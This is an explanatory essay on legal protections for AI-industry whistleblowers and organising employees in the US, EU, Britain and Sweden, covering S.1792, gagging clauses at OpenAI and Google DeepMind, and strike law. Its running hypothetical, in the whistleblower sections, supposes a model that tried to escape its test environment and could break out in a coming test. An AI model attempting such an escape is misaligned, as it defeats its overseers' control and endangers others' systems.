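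### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

S.1792 would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any business. They could report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or public health or safety. LawAI considers the bill's most important feature to be its protection for reporting dangers even when no law has been broken.

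The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, so courts have decades of experience with it. They consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is, and do not require a catastrophe. A general fear that AI might get out of control would not meet this standard, but a report that a particular model had already tried to leave its test environment, and that the next test was due on Monday, would have a good chance of meeting it. The engineer could also rely on the words "national security", because a cyberattack can threaten national security without injuring anyone.

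Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the disputed words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill. They argue that no other federal whistleblower law contains such a requirement, that the bill never defines an appropriate response, and that a whistleblower would have to show both the danger and the employer's inadequate response. An employer could then cite any response, however superficial, to claim that the employee had no protection.

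This overstates the burden somewhat. S.1792 protects people who report conduct they "reasonably believe" to be a violation, so the engineer would have to prove only that a reasonable person could think the company's response was inadequate, not that it was. This is fairly easy to show because the engineer's manager gave no answer at all.

The wording causes more trouble for an employee who raises the alarm early. When someone first tells a manager about a danger, the company can hardly have failed to respond, because it has had no chance to. Read literally, the bill would not protect this first internal warning, the one companies and regulators should most want to hear. Deleting the words seems better. Defenders of the wording could object that safety testers report dangers every day as part of their job, so without some such limit every routine test report would become a protected disclosure.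 But protecting those reports would burden an employer little if it does not punish people for making them.

S.1792 also sets deadlines that could mislead employees. It gives them up to six years to sue, but they must first complain to the Department of Labor and wait up to 180 days for a decision. These complaints would follow the procedures of an aviation law that gives employees only 90 days to file. An employee who relied on the six-year limit could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the claim.

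Under the bill, an employee who won their case would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. The bill does not mention company shares. Gitau and colleagues think that an employee could probably recover vested equity (shares already earned), but that courts have not settled whether lost pay includes shares not yet earned. One court has held that stock options are not wages.

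Self-reported figures put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% is equity. If the rest is salary, it comes to roughly $240,000–310,000, and twice that is $480,000–620,000. Double pay would roughly make up for the shares missed in one year out of work, even if the court counted only salary. It would not make up for several years of future shares, particularly if their price had risen sharply since the company promised them. Naming equity in the bill would remove the doubt about whether a court would count it.

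Awards of this size would also do little to deter a large developer. Gitau and colleagues compare a payout of $600,000 with the $6 billion that one company might spend on shares for its staff in a year. The bill contains no fine for retaliation, so they propose one of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or up to $300 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion.

Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship. If they lose their jobs, they may have to leave the country and give up years of progress towards permanent residence. A court may eventually order reinstatement, but the employee may already have had to leave. Gitau and colleagues would treat the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation and let the employee stay and work while the complaint is pending. They would grant this protection on credible evidence rather than after a final judgment.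 Protection that came only after a judgment would probably not reassure someone deciding whether to speak.

Employees of an outside evaluation organisation may discover that an AI developer reported only its favourable results or designed a test to make a model look less capable. The developer does not employ them, and under some partnerships it pays their organisation nothing. S.1792 forbids retaliation only by an employer, which it defines as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. It would probably stop the evaluation organisation from firing the employee, but the developer could still end the organisation's access to its models. An organisation that depends on that access has good reason to discourage its staff from reporting.

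Gitau and colleagues would protect any person or organisation that a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They would also ban retaliation by any entity that can influence the whistleblower's work through a contract. Congress made a similar correction in 2010, when it extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to subsidiaries after officials had dismissed many complaints because the employee worked for one.

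The bill also does not protect an engineer who refuses to run the dangerous test, or a colleague who helps the engineer write to Congress before any investigation has begun. It does not cover reports that a developer has violated only state law, although states have written most American AI safety law so far.

### Progress in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. PolicySoup's page tracking the bill lists it as still in committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

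Supporters have therefore tried to attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on December 8. If the final act includes the amendment, most of the analysis of S.1792 will apply to a law in force. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress.

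A broader proposal could add federal whistleblower protections but remove some state ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. It is apparently the Great American AI Act, which Sayidali and colleagues say has its own whistleblower protections, though they consider Grassley's bill stronger. Congress has rejected an override before, and MeriTalk reports that negotiators left one out of the fiscal 2026 defence bill after strong opposition from both parties.

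An override could weaken protection even if it left every whistleblower law in place. California's section 1102.5 is a general employment law and would probably survive. But if developers no longer had to follow their published safety frameworks, employees could no longer report breaches of those frameworks as violations under it. The effect on whistleblowers would then depend on whether the federal law protected reports of danger without the "failure to appropriately respond" condition.

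### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers far more people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and the staff of suppliers, as long as they learned of the breach through work. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report, and organisations for which the whistleblower works. If a developer cancelled an evaluator's contract because one of the evaluator's employees had reported the developer, the evaluator could claim protection. This largely closes the gap left by S.1792.

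The rule of proof is also more generous to employees. Once they show that they made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. Employees do not have to show that the report was a contributing factor in the harm.

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the EU whistleblower directive to violations of the act from August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. For about eight months, people who used the tool therefore lacked the directive's protection unless their report also concerned a field the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed delaying some other parts of the AI Act, but not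 Article 87.

The directive covers breaches of law rather than dangers, but the AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing a model. An engineer who thought the company was ignoring the possibility of a break-out could report a breach of this duty, even though no law forbids the test itself. The directive also covers breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

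The company might object that the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model reaches the market. It is still unclear how this exemption fits with the duty to manage risks from development. This uncertainty matters less to the engineer than to the company, because a whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the directive covered it.

EU countries may protect more than the directive requires. France also protects reports of a threat to the general interest, and Ireland protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger. An engineer in Paris or Dublin might therefore be protected without identifying any breach. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but would find it hard to use European rules to challenge a dismissal in California.

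Whistleblowers in the EU can also go public if they have reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or sometimes six. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority would probably conceal or ignore it. If the test were due on Monday, the engineer could have a case for talking to a newspaper on Friday, provided that there was a breach to report.

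### Britain

British law has protected reports of danger since 1999, when amendments to the Employment Rights Act 1996 took effect. To be protected, workers must reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm. These include likely danger to the health or safety of even one person, whereas SB 53 requires a risk to more than 50 people.

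A person does have to be in danger, though. If the break-out would only destroy another company's data, the engineer would need a different argument, such as that the developer was about to breach a legal obligation. Tribunals read "legal obligation" widely, and it can include duties under contracts and negligence law as well as statutes. A developer that carelessly lets its model attack another company may well have breached such a duty.

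The word "likely" is another obstacle. In a 2004 case about legal obligations, an appeal tribunal interpreted it as more probable than not. An engineer who put the chance of a break-out at 20% would fail that test. If people's safety was at stake, the engineer could argue that a one-in-five chance of serious harm already endangers them. SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk" and New York's "substantial and specific danger" are easier to apply to improbable but severe harms, which include much of what AI safety researchers worry about.

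British law protects workers most readily when they report to their employer. It also protects them when they report to a regulator on an official list, if they reasonably believe that the matter falls within that regulator's field and that the allegation is substantially true. Britain has no general AI regulator, so it is often unclear who should receive a warning about a model. A worker who goes to a newspaper or a body outside the list must meet stricter conditions, which include not acting for personal gain and, in most cases, having told the employer first or having good reason not to. Fewer conditions apply when the matter is exceptionally serious.

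The act voids any agreement, including an employment contract or a settlement, to the extent that it would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. A gagging clause remains valid for everything else, so workers still have to judge whether their disclosure qualifies before they ignore the clause. The act has no equivalent of Rule 21F-17, under which a regulator can punish a company for using such a clause.

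In Britain, dismissed workers can ask for interim relief, which may keep them on full pay until the final hearing, but they have to apply within seven days. Compensation has no upper limit, which matters for people with large amounts of equity, although they still have to prove what the shares would have been worth. Outside evaluators have less protection than in the EU. An evaluator's employee can bring a claim against the evaluator, but usually not against a developer that responds by cutting off access.

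### Trade secrets

Employers mainly object that wider protection would expose trade secrets. According to LawAI, if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could acquire a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by hiring someone who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

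None of these laws protects an employee who takes secrets to a competitor, and the American ones protect only reports to managers and authorities. For companies that still worry about their secrets, LawAI suggests protecting reports of danger only if they are made to a designated government office that can keep the information secure.

If the law protects only reports to authorities, an employee whose authority lacks expertise or fails to act can either keep quiet or go public without protection. Gitau and colleagues would therefore protect public disclosure where earlier reports had brought no adequate action, where the danger was imminent and serious, or where reporting through official channels would be futile. They would exclude classified information. Their conditions resemble those in the EU, and would still protect most trade secrets because an employee would normally have to try a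 confidential route first.

American law does not fully protect even confidential reports to the government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law, and includes the design of the test environment as evidence, may fall outside this immunity. Section 1102.5 also does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets.

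S.1792 doesn't solve this problem. It would protect "any lawful act" of reporting but does not amend the 2016 law, so a developer could argue that the engineer acted unlawfully by handing over the design and had therefore lost the bill's protection. The engineer could reply that the bill classes a mishandled danger as an "AI violation", but relying on a court to read the two statutes that way would be a considerable risk. A cautious lawyer might advise leaving out the technical details, which an expert at the agency would need to believe the report. Congress could fix this by extending the 2016 immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers. Companies would lose little, because the secrets would still go only to officials and lawyers.

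## Which collective action labour law protects

Engineers who object to a project can jointly refuse to work on it, even if they have no wrongdoing to report. Labour law protects many joint refusals to work, but legislators wrote it mainly for disputes about pay and working conditions. Action over what a company builds, or for whom, may not be protected.

Suppose engineers at an AI developer want a right to refuse military projects. They could strike for that right, or keep working and turn down only the military tasks. Technicians at a data centre that serves the developer, or workers at a chip maker, might also stop work to support them. This would be secondary action, because they work for a different employer.

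| Action | United States | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers strike for a right to refuse military projects | Probably protected, even without a union, but the company can hire permanent replacements | Protected if a union calls it after a valid ballot and the dispute is mainly about the engineers' own work | Lawful if a union calls it and no collective agreement in force rules it out |
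| Engineers keep working but refuse military tasks | They risk dismissal | Protected on the same terms as a strike, but the company can withhold pay | Lawful on the same terms as a strike |
| A union calls out data-centre or chip workers in support | The union risks damages, the workers dismissal | The union risks damages, the workers dismissal | Lawful if the engineers' strike is lawful |

### Strikes and petitions in the United States

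Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act protected seven machinists who walked out of a bitterly cold workshop, even though they had no union and had made no specific demand.

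AI staff may find it harder to show that a protest concerns their interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), a paper company had stopped workers from handing out a union newsletter at its plant. Part of the newsletter criticised a presidential veto of a minimum wage increase, although the workers already earned more than the proposed minimum. The Court ruled for the workers, partly because the minimum wage influences other wages. It also confirmed that employees may appeal to legislators and support people who work for other employers. But it assumed that some activities are too weakly connected to employees' interests for the Act to protect them, and it left the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, to decide where the limit lies.

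A software company in Vermont fired four employees over a spreadsheet for sharing salaries. The Board found the dismissals illegal, and a federal appeals court enforced part of its order in May 2026, according to the NLRB (2026). By contrast, in April 2026 the Board upheld the dismissal of a Korean Resource Center employee who had sent an email about one of the organisation's projects. According to Bloomberg Law's case summary (2026), the Board agreed that the email was concerted activity but found that it was not for the mutual aid of coworkers, and that the employee would have lost protection anyway because of the email's language.

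The engineers would therefore do better to demand the right to decline military tasks than to demand that the company cancel a military contract. A right to decline concerns their own duties and what the company can discipline them for. The contract is a matter of the company's choice of customers, and the Act probably does not protect a strike over that. The company could still argue that the engineers are really trying to end the contract, and they cannot be sure that the Board would disagree.

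Petitions and open letters have to meet the same test. A letter asking Congress to protect AI staff who report dangers concerns the signatories as employees, but one asking Congress to slow down AI development mostly concerns them as members of the public, unless they connect the request to something like the automation of their own jobs. Attacking the employer's product is even riskier. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets disparaging their station's programmes without mentioning their dispute with it.

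American law treats refusing only the military tasks worse than a full strike, though the refusal may seem more moderate. The Act does not protect partial strikes, in which employees keep drawing their pay while choosing which duties to perform, so the engineers would have to stop work altogether. An engineer who refuses alone usually has no protection under the Act either. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law reported, the Board upheld the dismissal of a GE Appliances employee who had objected to mandatory overtime.

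The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline or direct other employees. An AI developer could therefore fire a research team's leader for joining a strike, even though the law would protect the rest of the team. Engineers who direct only AI agents are probably not supervisors, because the definition refers to authority over other employees. Court rulings also exclude managers who shape company policy, which might include senior safety staff who write the rules for releasing models.

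Even a protected strike has risks. The company cannot fire strikers for striking, but if it has committed no unfair labour practice, it can hire permanent replacements, and strikers then return only as suitable jobs become vacant. Engineers whom the company fires illegally cannot sue it under the Act, but they have six months to file a charge with the Board, whose general counsel decides whether to prosecute. The usual remedy is reinstatement and lost pay, minus what they earned elsewhere in the meantime, so an engineer whom a rival hires within a month may recover very little.

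### The Labor Board in 2026

The Board's membership and precedents have been unsettled since early 2025, when President Trump fired Board member Gwynne Wilcox. Perkins Coie's *Labor Law Today* (2026) explains that the firing left the Board without the three members it needs to issue decisions. It had three members again on January 7, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB's Cemex Decision* (2026). Ogletree Deakins' *The Practical NLRB Advisor* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has since overruled the 1935 precedent that limited presidents' power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A future president may be able to change the Board's majority just as abruptly.

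Republicans have held a 3–1 majority on the NLRB since August 2026. This gives them the three votes that the Board by custom needs to overturn a precedent, according to Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* (2026). In September the Board overturned a precedent for the first time under this majority, a ruling that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protests, as Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported. An organiser who swears at a manager during a walkout is now probably easier to fire. The decision rested partly on procedural findings, though, and Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* describes the Board's view of the underlying issue as still uncertain.

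The rule on severance agreements may change next. Under the 2023 decision *McLaren Macomb*, an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with overly broad confidentiality or non-disparagement terms. The Board applied that rule in April 2026 because it then lacked the three votes to change it, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*. The Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants it overturned. But in her brief against it, published by NLRB Research, she still calls the non-disparagement clause in that case unlawful, so a new rule would not necessarily permit every such clause. The present rule generally doesn't protect supervisors, because it rests on section 7.

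*Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026) also lists a decision on when one employee's complaint counts as group action, and another that allowed compensation for more than lost pay. Courts have repeatedly rejected this wider compensation. If the Board abandons it too, illegally dismissing workers who quickly find other jobs will cost employers less.

*Cemex*, another decision on the list, requires an employer to recognise a union that has majority support or promptly seek an election, and lets the Board order bargaining if the employer's misconduct spoils the vote. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against *Cemex* in 2026. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, enforced it the same year, so for now the decision can still help staff at developers based there.

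Union recognition would require the company to bargain over wages, hours and other terms of employment, but not over core business decisions. A union may propose limits on which customers the company takes, but it cannot lawfully strike to get those limits into a contract. It would have a better argument that the company must bargain over when engineers can decline an assignment.

### Secondary boycotts

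American law forbids unions from calling a strike at one company to make it stop doing business with another. If the technicians' union went on strike to make the data-centre operator stop serving the AI developer, a court could order the union to end the strike, and both companies could sue the union for damages. The technicians would also lose their protection from dismissal.

A political or moral motive does not make a secondary boycott legal under US law. In 1980, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. Their union had no dispute with the importer and wanted nothing for its members. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the union had organised an illegal secondary boycott.

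The ban on secondary boycotts applies to unions and their agents, so technicians who walked out without an organisation behind them would have a better case. They could cite *Eastex* on support for other employers' workers. But the Act defines a labour organisation broadly enough to include an informal committee that deals with management, and technicians covered by a union contract may have promised not to strike. The ban also does not apply when the supplier takes over the strikers' work. If the developer sent the striking engineers' projects to the data-centre operator's programmers, the operator would no longer count as neutral.

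If the developer ran the data centre itself and employed the technicians directly, they could join the engineers' strike as colleagues. Using an outside operator gives a developer legal protection against a joint stoppage, even if it chose the operator only to save money.

### Union recognition in Britain

A British union that wants recognition must first ask the employer. If that fails, it can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a public body that resolves disputes over recognition. Unions did so in November 2026 for staff of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The CAC checks that the union has enough members in the group it wants to represent, decides who belongs to the group if the union and employer cannot agree, and can order a ballot. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made ballots easier to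 win by removing the additional requirement that at least 40% of the whole group vote in favour.

The recognition procedure can be slow. In a case about security and reception staff, the Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026) came four weeks after the application, and acceptance is only the first stage. Deciding which workers belong in the group can then require a separate hearing. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes one such dispute, over Wikimedia's British staff, from the union's side. A union that applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025 lost just over a year later, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026), and an AI developer may release several models in that time.

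Since the end of October 2026, unions have also had a right to seek access to workplaces, and the CAC settles disputes. Within days, Google agreed to let the union Prospect recruit at its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Access lets organisers meet people who would be reluctant to approach a union themselves.

When the CAC imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind's management relies on this limit against staff who want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. The argument is sound about compulsory bargaining, but a company can agree to discuss more, and a union can strike over subjects that the company has no duty to discuss. A union can also call a strike without being recognised.

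### Strikes in Britain

A strike usually breaches the strikers' contracts, and a union that calls one would normally owe damages for inducing the breach. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 gives the union immunity if it acts in a "trade dispute". A trade dispute is one between workers and their own employer that relates wholly or mainly to subjects the Act lists, including terms of employment, the allocation of work and discipline.

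In 1977, the Court of Appeal stopped a broadcasting union from blocking the broadcast of a football final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. Lord Denning suggested that the union might have had a trade dispute if it had first asked the BBC for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. That reasoning could help engineers who demand a right to refuse military projects. But a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, warned in 1982 that a union could not turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute merely by asking the employer to write its demand into employment contracts.

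A 2003 House of Lords ruling is closer to the engineers' case. Teachers had refused to teach a disruptive pupil while carrying on with their other work, and the court accepted that this was a trade dispute about their terms of employment. Engineers who object to writing targeting software could make the same argument. However, the teachers had to deal with the pupil themselves, while the engineers might be mainly concerned about people abroad. The union could lose if records showed that the campaign mainly wanted to end the company's military sales.

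The union must also hold a postal ballot and give the employer notice. In February 2026, the notice period fell from 14 days to 10, and a successful ballot now authorises action for 12 months instead of six. The longer mandate makes it easier for AI staff to time a strike for the days before a release. The 2025 Act also provides for ending the rule that at least half of those entitled to vote must do so. Ministers linked this change to the introduction of electronic voting.

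If the strike meets these conditions, the company cannot fairly dismiss people for taking part. This protection used to end after 12 weeks in most cases, but the 2025 Act removed the limit. Engineers who walk out without a union's backing are not covered. American law protects them more, although British strikers with a union have more freedom to refuse particular tasks. A group letter on its own has no general protection in Britain unless it counts as a union activity or a protected disclosure.

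The technicians could not lawfully support the engineers, because Britain bans nearly all secondary action and the 2025 Act kept the ban. Either company could ask a court to stop the action, and the largest unions can owe up to £1 million in damages per claim. The technicians would also lose their special protection from dismissal. They could instead ask their own employer for a right to refuse work on military systems and ballot for a strike over that demand. A court would then have to decide whether the dispute was really with their employer or the strike was secondary action in support of the engineers.

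### Sympathy action in Sweden

Sweden's constitution protects the right of unions to take industrial action unless a law or agreement provides otherwise. The main limit is the peace obligation, which bars a union from striking to change a collective agreement that binds it while the agreement is in force. Engineers whose employer had no such agreement could strike for one that included a right to refuse military projects. Sweden's co-determination law expressly allows agreements on how employers direct work, so the subject of such a strike is less of an obstacle than in Britain. A strike against the government's defence policy would be harder to justify, since Swedish law permits political strikes mainly as brief protests.

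The peace obligation does not stop workers from taking sympathy action. The technicians' union could call them out on strike even if it had a collective agreement with the data-centre operator, as long as the engineers' own strike was lawful and the union gave the required notice. It could also tell them to refuse work only for the AI developer and keep serving other customers, as Swedish unions have done in their dispute with Tesla. The developer would then lose its computing capacity, while the technicians would lose little pay and their employer would keep most of its business.

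## Contracts and company policies on speaking out

Employees who want to speak out also have to consider the contracts they have signed. A non-disparagement clause goes further than an NDA and forbids criticism of the employer, even when the critic reveals nothing confidential. An engineer could breach one by telling a newspaper that the company's published safety report is careless.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

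Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars, according to a Vox report that Willison quotes.

Employees had little warning of this. Their original contracts mentioned only a "general release", which normally means that both sides give up legal claims against each other. The ban on criticism was in the much longer document they received on leaving. A separation letter quoted on Hasnain's site gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

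Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He stood to lose nearly $2 million, which he estimated was at least about 85% of his family's net worth. He did not yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to remain free to say it. Most people would find it hard to judge what that freedom is worth on the day they leave, though the price of keeping it is clear. He was still not free to reveal secrets, because he had agreed to keep them when he was hired.

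Vox published its report on May 17. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the clause but said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would drop the clause from its exit papers, as Business Insider reported. He also said he had not known about it and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

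Leaked documents made these explanations harder to accept. In April 2023, Altman had signed papers that gave the holding company managing OpenAI's equity very wide powers over former employees' holdings. Executives sign many papers without reading every page, so his signature does not prove that he knew about these powers. Kwon's position is more awkward because his signature was on the separation letter, which stated the condition plainly. OpenAI then released most former employees from the ban. The main exception was agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

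Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back anyone's equity may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the clause was harmless, because a company never has to carry out such a threat if everyone signs and keeps quiet. The secrecy probably also discouraged people from refusing. Those who had signed were not allowed to discuss the agreement, so someone willing to refuse alongside others could not easily find out whether anyone else had refused.

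In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that the contracts required staff to waive their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. Such terms would probably breach SEC Rule 21F-17. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

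### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat. Six signed anonymously, including all those still at OpenAI. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

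The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. To give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. To support open criticism and let employees raise such risks in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
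4. Not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The ban on gagging agreements is the easiest of these to check, because anyone who has the contract can read it. The request for anonymous reporting is demanding because the anonymity must be verifiable. A hotline doesn't meet that standard if its operator could look up who called but promises not to, because the caller has to trust the promise.

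Companies have stronger reasons to reject the last request than the others. It would protect people who publish secrets that competitors can read, and someone has to decide whether the other channels failed. If a board investigates a report and concludes that the model is safe, it will think the channel worked, but the employee who made the report may think it failed. The signatories narrowed this problem by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process wherever one exists, but people can still disagree about what is adequate.

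### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

In a similar dispute at Google DeepMind in London, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on routing power more efficiently through electricity grids, resigned on October 20, 2026. She objected to Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud contract with Israel, and to a deal that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped working in April, the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, and used up her sick leave and holidays. Google has said its work for Israel is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military uses.

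Liguori had first tried to raise the subject inside the company. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager turned down her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. Liguori also said that when she posted news articles in internal channels, those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against aggressive language.

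After resigning, she gave interviews and shared her employment contract, which bars staff for life from expressing negative opinions about DeepMind. This non-disparagement clause was the main obstacle to speaking out, since much of what she criticised was already public and an NDA would not have stopped her from discussing it. She told Breese that she had been prepared for dismissal but regarded being sued by Google as a different kind of risk.

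Steinhorn reports that Liguori says she found no other frontier developer with such a restrictive clause. That can only be true of current contracts, because OpenAI's old exit agreement was at least as strict. Outsiders would also have difficulty checking the claim, since developers rarely publish the agreements their employees sign.

Her resignation and another over military work in the same month led British colleagues to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Many found the same clause. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) reports that dozens joined a discussion on an internal platform, where some criticised the clause openly and others posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. On November 3, The Washington Post published an account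 based on one of the contracts and on interviews with two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared consequences from the company. They raised a wider concern than Liguori's, saying that such clauses could stop researchers from warning the public about the risks of AI in general.

In response, a Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the restriction to former employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). A spokesperson said that new contracts no longer extend it beyond the end of employment, and that staff have internal channels for concerns about safety and responsibility. The employees wanted Google to delete the clause from existing contracts as well. By December 1, according to Steinhorn, the company was considering amending them retroactively, while a union campaign was under way.

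Google's promise is useful to people who have left. An English court might well refuse to let the company sue someone who had relied on it, although Google could perhaps withdraw the promise for future criticism. Current DeepMind employees are the ones who see the latest test results, but they gain much less, because neither the promise nor the change to new contracts frees them to criticise the company while they work there.

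British law voids the clause only where it would prevent a protected disclosure. That probably does not help an employee who thinks a lawful military contract is immoral, because saying so usually expresses an opinion about a business decision rather than disclosing wrongdoing.

### How an unenforceable clause can silence people

One DeepMind employee told The Washington Post that even if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). The clause may have a more ordinary explanation, such as being a standard term that nobody had reviewed for years. But employees who read it can't tell why it is there, so a forgotten term may frighten them as much as a deliberate threat.

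Even if a clause is unenforceable, an employee may have to be sued before a court will refuse to apply it. Suppose a former engineer would certainly win such a lawsuit but would have to spend $500,000 on lawyers, and puts the chance of being sued at 5%. The expected cost of speaking out is $25,000. The engineer would probably accept that cost if they believed a model could kill thousands of people, but probably not to tell a journalist that a safety test was badly designed, since this would only slightly improve the journalist's article.

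The public may therefore lose a lot of ordinary expert comment while still hearing from the few people who are most alarmed or angry. This makes those critics easier to dismiss as unrepresentative.

Research on non-compete clauses, which forbid people to join a competitor, supports the idea that contract clauses affect behaviour even without court enforcement. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 American workers and found that those with non-competes were less likely to move to competitors even in states whose courts do not enforce them. Workers' beliefs about whether the employer would sue seemed to matter more than the law. People deciding whether to criticise a former employer must also guess how it will react, although criticising an employer is not the same as changing jobs.

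Liguori thinks employees guess too pessimistically. She told Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) that the boundaries people perceive differ from the real ones. Her own case partly supports this, since Google promised not to enforce the clause after she breached it. But she had a great deal of press coverage at the time. Publicity gives less protection to a former employee who posts a critical comment that nobody reports, and that person would be sensible to want the promise in writing.

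### Equity that employees cannot sell

Kokotajlo and Liguori faced different threats partly because OpenAI was private, while Google's parent company is publicly traded. Google employees can sell their shares soon after they vest and put the money where Google cannot reach it. OpenAI employees held profit-sharing units that they could normally sell only at events the company organised.

Employees of technology start-ups often accept lower salaries in exchange for equity that could be worth much more later. One employment lawyer called it "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten equity that staff had already earned, according to Business Insider. OpenAI's documents also allowed it to exclude people from the sales where they could sell their equity, which could cause them losses even if the company cancelled nothing. For example, if a former employee with $2 million in equity were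 excluded from an annual sale and the price halved before the next one, the equity would sell for $1 million less.

Excluding an employee from a share sale is also harder to challenge than cancelling their equity. The company can say that the sale had limited room, and the employee still owns the equity on paper. A ban on cancelling vested equity would still allow such exclusion, so the signatories of the 2024 letter were right to ask companies not to *hinder* vested benefits. A developer that accepted their wording would have to let its critics sell on the same terms as everyone else.

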